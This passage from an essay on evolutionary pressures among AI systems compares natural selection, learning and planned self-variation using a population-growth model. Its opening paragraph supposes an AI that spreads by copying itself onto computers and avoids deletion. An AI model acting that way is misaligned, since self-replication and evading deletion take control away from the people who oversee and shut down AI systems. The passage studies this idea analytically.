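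In the wild, the link with intelligence could be weaker still. Müller and his co-authors give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without a brain. An AI that spread by copying itself would need to be capable enough to find computers and avoid deletion. Beyond that level, a larger model might be at a disadvantage, because it would be slower to copy and harder to hide.

Sufficiently intelligent AIs might plan their development, as breeders do. Boudry and Friederich expect this, so natural selection would matter less as intelligence rose. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare this planned evolution with two other kinds. In their model, adaptation by ordinary natural selection can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Adaptation is faster if individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, provided they learn well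 enough. It is faster still if they also create several variants of themselves and keep the best.

But speed doesn't help if they judge the variants by the wrong standard. In Lo and Zhao's model, conditions favour one action with probability *p* and another the rest of the time, and anyone who picks the wrong action leaves no offspring. A population grows fastest in the long run if a fraction *p* of its members choose the first action. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the loss in average logarithmic growth per generation is

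p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the first action is right 70% of the time, but the AIs' own test gives its highest score to an even split between the two actions. Trying more variants gets the AIs to an even split sooner, and their test scores rise as they approach it. Their population then typically grows about 8% less per generation than one that splits 70 to 30, and is less than half as large after ten generations.
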